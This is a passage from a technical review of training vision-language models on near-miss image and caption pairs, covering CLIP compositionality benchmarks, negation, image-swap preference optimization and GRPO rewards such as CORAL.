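A model passes the ordinary test if it scores the original caption above the hard negative. To pass the stricter test, it must score both correct captions above the hard negative. *Brittleness* is the share of cases in which the hard negative scores between the two correct captions, so the model accepts one and rejects the other. Random guessing would give 50% on the ordinary test and 33.3% on both the stricter test and brittleness. People scored at least 97% on both tests.

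Kamath and colleagues tested plain CLIP and seven fine-tuned versions of it, four of which are in the table. SVLC and DAC-LLM were both trained on captions with replaced words, and DAC-LLM was also trained on longer captions written by a language model.

| Model | Replacements, ordinary | Replacements, strict | Replacements, brittleness | Swaps, ordinary | Swaps, strict | Swaps, brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
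| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 | 60.5 | 49.6 | 21.7 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 26.4 |
| CREPE-Replace | 73.7 | 53.9 | 23.9 | 71.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 39.9 | 72.4 | 61.6 | 20.8 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 72.0 | 61.1 | 21.6 |

DAC-LLM leads CLIP by 26 points on the ordinary replacement test but by only 2 on the strict one. Some drop is unavoidable because the strict test demands more. A model that guessed would lose 16.7 points, so CLIP's drop of 14.9 is unremarkable, but DAC-LLM's drop of 38.7 needs an explanation. However, most of the fine-tuned models still beat CLIP on the strict test, and on swaps all of them did except a version of SVLC trained with added paraphrases.

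### Why detecting the alteration is enough

Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every small alteration makes the caption wrong. A model can therefore keep its loss low without learning which alterations change the meaning. It can give high scores to captions that roughly fit the picture and look unaltered, and low scores to any that look altered. This is the change-detector from the first section, applied to captions instead of X-rays.

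The first of their two supporting observations is that the fine-tuned models give lower scores to all altered captions, even when the change is harmless. On the replacement test, CLIP's average scores were 0.234 for the original caption, 0.226 for the hard negative (a wrong caption) and 0.229 for the hard positive (a harmless rewording). DAC-LLM's were 0.160, 0.134 and 0.131, so it scored harmless rewordings slightly lower than wrong captions. Its scores for the originals were also lower than CLIP's, which matters to anyone who uses a fixed cutoff to filter pictures or grade captions.

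The accuracy figures are consistent with this. In 38.7% of cases, DAC-LLM scored the original caption above the hard negative but the rewording below it, a share found by subtracting its strict score from its ordinary one. The reverse happened in only 1.4%. For CLIP, the two shares were about 15% and 8%. Awkward wording may explain a little of this, since more than a third of the reworded relations only replaced "in" with "within", as in "white horse within field". But CLIP was tested on the same awkward captions and penalized them far less.

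The pattern disappears on swaps. DAC-LLM rejected the reordered caption in 10.9% of cases and the original in 10.7%. For NegCLIP, the figures were 14.2% and 12.2%. This does not refute the explanation, because "the open door and the crouched cat" looks no more altered than the original. The swap test is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model has learned to detect alterations.

The evidence that the habit transfers between kinds of edit is weaker. Models trained on replacements averaged 23.2% brittleness on swaps, slightly above CLIP's 21.7%, but two of the five were at or below CLIP's level. Models trained on swaps averaged 20.7% on replacements, less brittle than CLIP. The replacement scores are therefore the main evidence for the explanation.

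### Training on harmless rewordings as well

If the problem is that every alteration in training changes the label, adding alterations that preserve it should help. Kamath and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 to write a hard positive for each of 591,753 COCO captions, and a program to make a hard negative for each. They then fine-tuned CLIP on various combinations of these captions.

| Fine-tuning | Replacements, ordinary | Replacements, strict | Replacements, brittleness | Swaps, strict | Swaps, brittleness |
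|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard negatives only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 60.5 | 25.1 |
| Both | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 | 61.1 | 22.9 |
| Both, replacements only | 70.9 | 59.0 | 17.8 | 55.6 | 26.5 |
| Both, swaps only | 63.9 | 51.6 | 18.6 | 61.9 | 21.2 |
| Hard positives only | 58.5 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 51.2 | 25.0 |

Adding hard positives reduced brittleness on replacements from 21.0% to 16.9% and raised strict accuracy by 2.3 points, but lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by 4.9 points. Judged by the ordinary test alone, the hard positives would have seemed harmful.

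Training on hard positives alone gave the lowest brittleness on replacements, but poor accuracy. That model had learned the opposite habit of ignoring alterations, so it often scored the wrong caption above both correct ones. Low brittleness is therefore useful only when strict accuracy is also high.

Invariance learned from one kind of edit did not transfer to the other. The model trained on both types of replacement had a brittleness of 26.5% on swaps, no better than the 25.4% of CREPE-Replace, which was trained without hard positives. The model trained on swaps scored only 51.6% on the strict replacement test. Teaching a model to ignore harmless rewordings in general would require training it on many kinds of them. Even the model trained on both kinds remained almost 40 points behind people on replacements.

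Kamath and colleagues write that adding looser paraphrases to SVLC's training made it more oversensitive, but in their results brittleness fell from 39.9% to 29.8% on replacements and rose 2 points on swaps. Strict accuracy hardly changed on replacements and fell from 61.6% to 45.4% on swaps.

### Larger and newer models

All of these experiments used pre-2025 models, mostly fine-tuned versions of a small CLIP from 2021. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) tested for the same effect with SugarCrepe++, a 2024 extension of SugarCrepe that adds a second correct caption in different words. For "The dog is chasing a cat", the second caption might be "The cat is being chased by a dog". DAC-LLM scored 89.4% on SugarCrepe's replaced words, but 53.7% when it also had to rank the second correct caption above the altered one. Plain CLIP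 scored 80.0% and 69.5%, so fine-tuning had made the model clearly worse on the harder test.

Peleg and colleagues also applied NegCLIP's training method to a larger CLIP. Accuracy on replaced words rose from 79.5% to 82.8% on SugarCrepe but stayed at about 70.6% on SugarCrepe++. Accuracy on swapped words rose by 8.6 points on SugarCrepe and 5.8 points on SugarCrepe++, so the larger model showed the same mix of real and apparent gains.

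Their alternative, CLIC, joins two unrelated pictures side by side and gives the combined image four correct captions and one wrong one. Two of the correct captions contain the same sentences in opposite orders, and an extra loss term pulls their embeddings together. The wrong caption is made by swapping a word in one picture's description with a word in the other's. When the researchers added the components one at a time, the wrong caption alone improved SugarCrepe but not SugarCrepe++. Adding the extra correct captions and the loss term improved SugarCrepe++ considerably and lowered SugarCrepe slightly, much as Kamath and colleagues' results would suggest.

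CLIC also helped CLIPS, a more recent model that was already strong on these tests. Its SugarCrepe++ accuracy rose from 79.3% to 84.9% on replaced words and from 60.6% to 75.1% on swapped ones, and it became slightly better at finding pictures and captions. But CLIPS did slightly worse after CLIC when the test compared captions only with each other, so the text encoder had not become better at recognising paraphrases in general. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related weakness in language models without such fine-tuning. They sometimes place a sentence closer to one that shares its words than to one that shares its meaning.

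Image-text models also often miss a false detail added to a caption. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) paired short correct descriptions with versions that add one error. CLIP scored the correct description higher in only 34.0% of cases, perhaps because the longer version still mentions more of what the picture might contain. NegCLIP's training on swapped words had not taught it to check added words. It reached 53.8% overall, but only 45.5% when the added error was a relation between two objects.

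Kargi and colleagues trained their model, CS-CLIP, on phrases as well as whole captions, contrasting "brown horse" with "white horse" for the same picture. It preferred a short, correct description to a longer one with a false detail in 76.4% of cases. A model that favoured short captions would also do well, so the researchers added a third description with a true extra detail. CS-CLIP ranked the true addition first, the short description second and the false addition last in 58.2% of cases, compared with one in six for guessing. The figure fell to 50.4% when a different language model wrote the false details, and to 42.2% on another picture collection. CS-CLIP therefore responds to the meaning of the added words, but not reliably.

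Other recent work still uses tests without a second correct caption. *HyFL-CLIP* (2026), a model for long captions, scored 62.07% on telling correct captions from subtly altered ones, compared with 54.01% for an earlier model. This score does not distinguish better reading from better detection of alterations.

### Learning what "no" means

The word "not" is especially prone to becoming a shortcut, as it did in the edited SNLI data. CLIP starts with the opposite fault and largely ignores the word. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested it on multiple-choice questions with four captions per picture. On one collection, it was right 82% of the time when the correct caption described something as present and 3% of the time when the correct caption described something as absent. Larger versions did no better overall.

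ConCLIP, an earlier attempt to fix this by fine-tuning on captions made from templates, learned to recognise the template. Alhamoud and colleagues found that it gives captions of the form "This image includes A but not B" nearly the same embedding whatever A and B are. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) found in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that ConCLIP returned unrelated pictures for negated search queries.

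A more promising design uses negation in both true and false captions, so that the word "no" doesn't give away the answer. *TNG-CLIP* (2025) adds a phrase to a correct caption saying that some object is absent, as in "There is a dog playing a ball, but not a boy around", and also negates whole captions to make them false. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) has separate training objectives for captions that negate a present object, which are false, and captions that negate an absent object, which are true. This resembles the balance in VitaminC.

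Measuring progress is difficult because many pictures can satisfy a query such as "a kitchen with no person", while the usual benchmarks count only one as correct. Sammani and colleagues instead had a larger model, Qwen3-VL, check whether each retrieved picture fitted the rest of the query and whether it contained the unwanted object. On queries from Alhamoud and colleagues' benchmark, NegCLIP's top result passed both checks 53.1% of the time and CLIP's 40.3%. But NegCLIP's top result also fitted the rest of the query more often, 62.0% of the time against 47.2%. Among the pictures that fitted, the unwanted object was absent from about 86% of NegCLIP's and 85% of CLIP's. NegCLIP's advantage therefore came almost entirely from finding the right scene rather than from excluding the unwanted object.

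On a simpler set of 900 short queries, CLIP passed both checks 44.9% of the time, NegCLIP 46.0% and ConCLIP 30.7%. A version of CLIP that Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned on millions of varied negated captions reached 53.1%.

Sammani and colleagues got a similar result, 54.3%, without fine-tuning CLIP. They trained a simple classifier to separate 4,000 captions from their negated versions using the text encoder's internal activations, and it was at least 99% accurate at one of the middle layers. They then shifted the activations for each negated query in the direction the classifier had found. With a smaller judge model, the fine-tuned version scored higher, 55.9% to 53.7%, so neither method is clearly better. The classifier's accuracy shows that CLIP registers the presence of a negation, which it could do from words such as "no" and "without". A search for a kitchen with no person also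 requires CLIP to represent which object is negated, and the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that it does.

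## Preference training that swaps the image

The models in the last section only score captions. Models that write answers about an image can also learn from near-miss pairs, often through *preference training*, which uses pairs of answers, one marked better than the other. The usual aim is to reduce *hallucinations*, statements about things that the image does not show.

The standard method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Each example has an image m, a question x, a preferred answer y and a rejected answer y′. Training starts from a copy of a fixed *reference model* and keeps track of how far each answer has moved from it:

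h(m, y) = β log [ π(y | m, x) / π_ref(y | m, x) ]

Here π is the probability from the model in training, π_ref is the reference model's, and β is a setting, often 0.1. A positive h means that training has made the answer likelier. With σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), the loss is

L = −log σ( h(m, y) − h(m, y′) )

The preferred and rejected answers come with the same image, so a model can strengthen its preference for one over the other without using the image. In *PEA-DPO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) split this preference into the part the model would have without the image and the part the image adds. The loss depends only on the sum of the two, so if the preferred answers in a dataset tend to be more cautious, a model can learn caution from the text alone.

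Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, trained Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference examples, once with their images and once without. The version trained without images scored about the same or slightly better on MMHal-Bench, a test of hallucination.

Preference training can also make a model rely less on images. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) ran DPO on 1,834 examples in which the image contained a false answer and the preferred response was the true one. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly followed whichever came last, the image or the text. After training, it followed misleading images less often, but it also favored the text more strongly when the text came last.

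Near-miss pairs remove this freedom, even with the ordinary loss. Suppose y is the better answer for image m and y′ is the better answer for image m′. If training widens the gap between the answers by the same amount d for both images, the loss over the pair is −log σ(d) − log σ(−d), which is at least 2 log 2, the same bound as in the first section. However, most preference datasets don't include such partner images.

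### Keeping the answer and changing the image

Wang and colleagues added a second comparison, which keeps the answer and changes the image:

L_swap = −log σ( h(m, y) − h(m′, y) )

For the chest X-ray, training should make the answer "yes, there is fluid" more likely with the scan that shows fluid than with the one that doesn't. A change that makes the answer more likely regardless of the image raises both terms of the comparison equally, so it cancels out.

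The swapped image m′ was a random crop of less than 20% of the original picture, so it was not a true near-miss. On Object HalBench, which checks descriptions for objects that are not in the picture, 44.3% of Bunny's descriptions contained such an object after DPO and 27.0% after the full method. Without the swap term, the figure was 40.3%. Using an unrelated picture as m′ gave 40.7%, so an easy contrast added almost nothing. Scores on questions with a false premise about the image rose from 1.50 to 4.17 out of 6. However, the model also mentioned fewer objects, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. On AMBER, another benchmark, its descriptions covered 67.4% of the objects present, down from 74.1% after DPO.

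The cropped image is always the rejected one, so a model can lower this loss by making every answer less likely on images that look cropped. Better edits alone don't solve this problem. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to delete or replace objects. These edits are much closer to near-misses than crops are, but the edited image was still always the rejected one.

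In *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore gave each picture its own correct answer and ran the comparison in both directions. Their method, S-VCO, also uses the model's probabilities without an image as a baseline. The matching image should make an answer more likely than this baseline, and the contradicting image should make it less likely. A model that lowers the probability of every answer on edited pictures does better in one direction of the comparison but worse in the other.

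They trained LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 11,000 pairs. Benchmark scores rose by 8.59% on average, compared with 5.98% when the comparison ran in only one direction. Ordinary fine-tuning on both pictures with their correct answers, the image counterpart of counterfactually augmented data, lowered scores by 1.96%.

### Lowering the loss by unlearning the answer

The swap loss depends on a difference, so it falls just as much when the answer becomes less likely with the near-miss as when it becomes more likely with the right image. It can fall even if the correct answer becomes less likely with both images. In this example, β is 1 and the answer starts at a probability of 0.30 with either image.

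| What training changes | Right image | Near-miss | Swap loss | Anchor term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Answer likelier with the right image | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Answer less likely with the near-miss | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Answer less likely with both | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.41 | 1.10 |

The last column shows the *anchor* term that Wang and colleagues used as a remedy, −log σ( h(m, y) − δ ), with δ normally set to 0. It penalises any fall in the probability of the preferred answer given the right image. Without it, Bunny's figure on Object HalBench rose from 27.0% to 34.3%.

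The anchor does not determine what the model should answer for the near-miss. Making "yes" less likely there is right, but the probability can go to any other answer. Running the comparison in both directions helps, because it also trains the model to make "no" more likely with the clear scan than with the other one. But neither direction compares "yes" with "no" for the same scan. A model that began at 75% "yes" for both scans could move to 60% for the clear scan and 90% for the other. The loss would fall in both directions, and the model would still answer "yes" to both. Further training should widen the gap, but relying on evidence requires the right answer in both cases, and only a comparison of the two answers for the same scan trains for that directly. *Learning More from Less* (2026), on questions about charts, combines the two kinds of comparison. For the original chart, the rejected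 answer is the one that would be correct for the altered chart.

### The term that does not cancel

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, raised a mathematical objection to swapping images, and Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, developed it further. DPO assumes that every answer has a reward r, and that the probability of preferring one answer to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. For the model that earns the most reward while staying close to the reference model, the reward works out as

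r(m, y) = h(m, y) + β log Z(m), where Z(m) = Σ_y π_ref(y | m, x) exp( r(m, y)/β )

Z, the *partition function*, makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for free text. Ordinary DPO doesn't need it, because both answers share an image and β log Z(m) cancels. When the image changes, part of it remains:

r(m, y) − r(m′, y) = h(m, y) − h(m′, y) + β log [ Z(m)/Z(m′) ]

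The swap loss leaves out the last term. To get a sense of its size, take β = 1, a reference model that answers "yes" with 90% probability for both scans, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the scan with fluid, Z = 0.9e + 0.1 ≈ 2.55. For the clear scan, Z = 0.9 + 0.1e ≈ 1.17. The missing term is log(2.55/1.17) ≈ 0.78 for "yes" and −0.78 for "no". A model that fitted the rewards perfectly would then have these gaps:

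| Answer | Gap in reward | Gap in the swap loss | Strength of the remaining push |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (right for the scan with fluid) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| "No" (right for the clear scan) | 1 | 1.78 | 0.14 |

The loss pushes three times as hard on "yes" as on "no", although the two preferences are equally strong. With the correct gap of 1, both pushes would have a strength of 0.27.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the missing term shifts the decision boundary arbitrarily for each example and limits performance. They are right that the swap loss does not follow from DPO's assumptions, but it is less clear that this does much harm. The loss still falls whenever the gap widens, so the offset changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction. In this example, the larger update goes to the answer that the prior favours, which is arguably where a model that follows its prior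 needs it. InfoNCE also compares matches with mismatches, and it is accepted without being derived from a theory of preferences.

There are two ways to make the term cancel. Liu and colleagues train the model to prefer y over y′ for the first image and y′ over y for the second, so each comparison involves only one image. Their method, SymMPO, applies the ordinary DPO loss to both members of a near-miss pair and adds terms that keep the two preference gaps similar and anchor the preferred answers.

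In IC-VCO, Deng and colleagues put both images into one prompt and add an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". Both answers then have the same prompt, so Z cancels. They randomize the order of the images and add a second comparison that targets the other image. Since users normally supply one image, the method also includes ordinary single-image DPO. When the two-image preference is correct and more confident, a further term pulls the single-image preference towards it.

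### Does the missing term matter in practice?

Deng and colleagues compared a loss that swaps the image with plain DPO on the same pairs. The swapped version trailed by 1.97 points when the second image was synthetic and by 0.56 points when it was an edited copy of the first. These results fit their objection, and nearly identical images might well have similar values of Z, which would explain the smaller gap. But the losses also differ in that only plain DPO compares the right answer with a tempting wrong one. The smaller gap would also appear if models had satisfied the swap loss by using coarse differences between the images, since edited pairs have fewer of those.

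Another check is the table of main results, which gives the average score over five benchmarks for two 7-billion-parameter models, first with synthetic pairs and then with edited ones.

| Method | Z cancels? | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 59.14 | 62.46 |
| DPO | yes | 60.32 / 60.40 | 64.97 / 66.08 |
| mDPO | not in the swap term | 61.64 / 62.02 | 65.70 / 66.24 |
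| S-VCO | no | 60.81 / 61.41 | 66.00 / 66.34 |
| SymMPO | yes | 61.50 / 62.11 | 65.88 / 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | yes | 62.83 / 63.35 | 66.26 / 66.82 |

If the missing term did serious damage, SymMPO should beat mDPO. Deng and colleagues compared the two, leaving out a part of SymMPO that needs extra rejected answers so that the data stayed comparable. Each method won two of the four comparisons, never by more than 0.2 points. In the original SymMPO experiments, the ranking depended on the benchmark. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 42.7% for SymMPO, 50.0% for mDPO and 49.0% for DPO. On Object HalBench, DPO was clearly best, with 12.9% against 19.5% for SymMPO and 19.9% for mDPO.

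IC-VCO scored highest in all four comparisons, by 0.26 to 1.24 points over the next best method, most likely because the model receives both images together during training. The two-image part of the model picked the preferred answer more often than the single-image part throughout training. The anchor mattered more than any other component that Deng and colleagues removed. Without it, IC-VCO's score with edited pairs fell from 63.35 to 61.15, below the scores of mDPO, S-VCO and SymMPO.

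### What edited pairs add

Text-to-image generators create synthetic partner images from a description, so each one shows a new scene. Deng and colleagues argue that such pairs teach a model to reject an image for its style or background. They instead start with an original picture, a correct answer and a flawed one. One model plans a small change to the picture and an image editor makes it. The planning model then rewrites the correct answer to match the edited picture and checks the result. This method produced 19,453 pairs, with an average CLIP similarity between the two pictures of 94.7, where identical pictures score 100. The average for synthetic pairs was 72.9.

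Replacing synthetic pairs with edited ones raised the score in every row of the table where a method used them. The gains, including those for V-DPO, another image-swapping method, ranged from 0.08 to 1.23 points. They are consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but they are weak evidence about style shortcuts because the edited data differ in other ways. Because the rewrites are small, Deng and colleagues could mark exactly which words changed, and they used these marks to focus the single-image loss for all methods. Without the marks, IC-VCO scored 63.10 with edited pairs, losing about half of its 0.52-point gain over synthetic pairs.

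During training, the models also ranked the preferred answer first less often on the edited pairs, which shows that the synthetic pairs contain easier cues. The easier cue could be style, as Deng and colleagues suggest, or a newly invented scene could contradict the answer in many obvious places. In the second case, the model would be using evidence, but only coarse evidence.

The average also combines gains on some questions with losses on others. For LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited pairs raised all six methods' accuracy by 2 to 6 points on AMBER's questions about whether an object exists, but lowered it on questions about relations between objects. IC-VCO's accuracy on relations fell from 75.6% to 70.5%, below the 74.5% of the model without preference training. Only 828 of the 19,453 edits changed a relation, which Deng and colleagues suggest as a possible cause. Joshi and He found a similar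 effect in text, where training on one kind of edit could make a model worse on other kinds.

Editing can leave traces that the original picture lacks, and Deng and colleagues list editing artifacts among the risks. Comparing in both directions protects against a model that favors original pictures over edited ones, but not against one that links the traces to a particular kind of answer. Of the 7,993 edits that concern whether something exists, 7,463 made a false detail from the flawed answer true, presumably in most cases by adding the object. In these pairs, a model could answer correctly for both pictures by saying that the object is there whenever it detects the editor's traces.

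Relying on traces left by the image editor would not help on AMBER, whose pictures date from 2023 and never went through this editor, so the gains there must come from something else. It is unknown how much of the training signal went into learning these traces. More edits that remove objects would weaken the link between the traces and an object's presence, just as editing in both directions weakened a similar link in Kaushik and colleagues' film reviews.

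### Images that provoke the model's own errors

A small edit is only useful if the model gets the edited picture wrong, so Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, selected pictures that caused errors. They repeatedly masked an object in a photograph, such as the sink in a kitchen, until an object detector no longer found it. The target model then described the masked picture ten times, and the picture became a training image if at least five descriptions still mentioned the sink. Feng and colleagues also mask parts of images, but they keep the version with the lowest CLIP similarity to the original, which the model may not get wrong.

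For each image, Yang and colleagues collected two model-written continuations of the same partial description. The rejected continuation mentions something the detector cannot find, and the preferred one does not. They trained with the ordinary DPO loss on the masked image alone, so Z cancels and the answer prior favors the rejected continuation.

The test consists of about 800 other masked photographs that misled several models. LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned the missing object in 68.6% of its descriptions before training and 18.8% afterwards. With SENTINEL, an earlier method that also compares single sentences, the figure was 38.8%. When asked directly whether the object was visible, the model wrongly answered yes 52.2% of the time before training and 28.1% afterwards. On the ordinary photographs of Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with a false object fell from 52.7% to 4.0%, but SENTINEL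 had already lowered it to 5.5%, so training on masked images mainly improved results on masked images.

The training never shows the kitchen with its sink and rewards the sentence that mentions the sink, so a model could succeed by mentioning sinks less often everywhere. The test would not detect this, because the object is always missing there too. Goyal, Baek and colleagues found a similar side effect with altered passages, which seemed to teach models to avoid the answer they remembered. Here the damage appears limited, since accuracy on VQA v2 fell only from 78.5% to 77.8% and scores on two of the three other general benchmarks improved.

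Yang and colleagues also added the other half through an image swap, with the original photograph as m and the masked one as m′, on top of SENTINEL's training data. The missing object then appeared in only 8.6% of descriptions, and the false-object rate on Object HalBench fell to 1.5%. But scores on all four general benchmarks were 0.4 to 1.4 points below SENTINEL's. They attribute this to the swap penalising the entire answer. If a description mentions a stove, a window and a sink, masking the sink makes only one detail false, but the loss also makes mentions of the stove and the window less likely. The model becomes less likely to describe anything in detail. Marking the changed words, as in IC-VCO, is one way to target the penalty more precisely.

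### When extra context changes nothing

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, measured how much context affects a model's preference. Their inputs contained an image, a question and a helpful caption. They computed the gap h(y) − h(y′) with the caption and subtracted the same gap without it. The difference was close to zero for models trained with DPO and two of its variants. Models with a larger difference tended to hallucinate less.

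The experiment removes only the caption and keeps the image, although the title suggests that DPO leaves models blind to their input. A model that reads the image well would gain little from a caption that repeats what the image shows, so a value near zero is compatible with full reliance on the image. Removing the caption also doesn't change the correct answer, so the altered input is not a near-miss.

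The proposed loss, C²-DPO, rewards a larger gap between two answers with the caption than without it. Each gap compares answers to the same input, so Z cancels and the objection to image swapping doesn't apply. The same construction would work for a near-miss image. Like the swap loss, C²-DPO can be satisfied in an unwanted way, here by shrinking the no-caption gap. Ko and colleagues prevent this by also applying DPO to the input without the caption.

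Both parts were necessary to improve on DPO with captions, which gave Qwen2-VL-2B a false-object rate of 2.5% on Object HalBench. Adding only the new comparison raised the rate to 3.5%, adding only the second DPO term raised it to 3.3%, and adding both lowered it to 1.6%. Other papers use 300 test items for this benchmark, and at that size the drop from 2.5% to 1.6% would be about three descriptions. The larger LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 5.9% to 4.8%.

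## Rewards for changing the answer when the image changes

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Unlike preference training, this doesn't require ranked pairs of answers. The rule can score two answers together, so it can directly reward a model for changing its answer when the image changes. However, a model can also change its answer without reading the image.

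Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, which earn rewards R₁ to R_G. The *advantage* of an answer compares its reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each step and usually penalises drift from a fixed reference model. If right answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and six of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

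### How a reward for correctness sharpens the answer prior

Suppose that "yes" is the right answer to 80% of X-ray questions of some form, and that the model does not use the image. Under the ordinary loss for labelled answers, the model does best by saying yes with probability 0.8. If it instead receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer, saying yes with probability p gives an average reward of 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p). This is highest when p is 1, so the reward favours always saying yes. Using the image would bring a higher reward, but to learn this the model must first produce, by chance, answers that depend on the image.

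In *ProSR*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this on questions about spatial relations. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on worked solutions, then applied GRPO with rewards for correct answers and the right format. On 480 diagnostic questions, accuracy with blank images rose from 36.9% to 53.5% during GRPO. The share of questions the model answered the same way with the blank image as with the real one rose from 38.5% to 57.9%. GRPO also raised average accuracy on five ordinary benchmarks from 60.8% to 64.0%, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

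Zafar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a medical model that another project had trained with GRPO on 23,000 questions about images. Without an image, its accuracy was 54.8%, compared with 34.5% for the model it started from. Its accuracy with the real image was only 4 points higher. This case is less clear because GRPO raised accuracy by less than 3 points when both models were given a blank grey image. The starting model did better with the grey image (43.5%) than with none, perhaps because it sometimes declined to answer when there was no image.

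*Evidence-RL* (2026), a paper on rewarding the use of visual evidence, formalizes the problem. If a reward depends only on the question and the answer, it is the same whether the model read the answer from the image or guessed it from the question, so training cannot favour one over the other. Checking against an answer key has the same weakness for any single image, but not for a near-miss pair, because no single answer is right for both images.

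### A bonus for a different answer

Zafar and colleagues trained CORAL to make ignoring the image costly. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general image-text model with 7 billion parameters, and retrieved 5,778 pairs from three medical question sets: 3,362 from PathVQA, 2,000 from PMC-VQA and 416 from SLAKE. The partner of each image is the most similar image with a different recorded answer, which does not guarantee a different correct answer to the same question. The average cosine similarity between partners, measured with CLIP, is 0.967. For an original image x and its partner x⁻, the reward is

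R = 1[answer for x is correct] + 0.5 × 1[answer for x differs from answer for x⁻]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Training ran for 2,000 steps with groups of eight answers, and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

A model earns 1.5 if it answers correctly for the original image and gives a different answer for the near-miss. The bonus does not depend on whether the second answer is correct, so a model that gets the near-miss wrong can earn as much as one that gets both images right.

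The bonus also rewards guessing. On a question with four options, a model that ignores the image and picks an option at random for each picture is right a quarter of the time, and its two answers differ three quarters of the time, so its average reward is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. A model that always gives the same answer never receives the bonus, so its average reward equals its accuracy. Random guessing therefore beats any fixed answer that is right less than 62.5% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, the average reward for guessing is 0.75.

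If training takes both answers into account, a model without the image gets the most reward by giving each answer as often as it is right. For the question where yes is right 80% of the time, this gets an average reward of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for always saying yes. The bonus can therefore undo the sharpening described above, so that the model returns to the prior it would have learned from labelled examples without using the image at all.

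Several things limit this exploit. A correct answer earns twice as much reward as a changed one, so guessing increases the reward only where the model cannot yet read the answer from the image. CORAL's training also penalises drift from the starting model, though with a weight of only 0.01. The incentive is weaker if training adjusts only the answer for the original image and treats the near-miss answer as fixed. A model that always answers yes to the 80% question then earns 0.8 for yes and would earn 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 for switching to no, so it keeps answering yes. With four options, it keeps its usual answer if that is right more than 62.5% of the time and the other three are equally likely, the same threshold as before.

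An alternative is to reward correct answers for both images. The table compares three rewards for a scan with fluid and a near-miss scan without it.

| Answer for scan with fluid | Answer for clear scan | CORAL's reward | One point per right answer | One point only if both are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

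In CORAL's column, a model earns more for getting both scans wrong than for getting only the clear one right. If each right answer earns one point, a model that ignores the image averages 1 point per pair however it divides its answers between yes and no, so it gains nothing by guessing. The same model averages at most 0.25 when only a fully correct pair earns a point, while a model that reads both scans correctly earns 1.

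Under the last reward, the model learns nothing from a group that contains no success. Random guesses among four options get both images right one time in sixteen, so this would happen in about 60% of groups of eight. Unlike CORAL's bonus, both alternatives also need a reliable answer to the same question for the near-miss image.

GRPO does not compare the two images, even when both are in the training data. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, point out that it standardises rewards within the group of responses to each prompt, so linking two prompts requires an added term. Their task is the reverse of CORAL's. They pair prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender, when that difference is irrelevant to the task, and adjust the rewards to close the gap in average quality between the two sets of responses.

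### What CORAL gained

Zafar and colleagues tested the models on 400 questions, 100 from each of four medical benchmarks. A shuffled image is the original cut into small squares and reassembled in random order. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, real image | Blank image | Shuffled image | No image | Same answer after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 34.5 | 51.8 |
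| CORAL | 63.3 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 50.8 | 69.8 |

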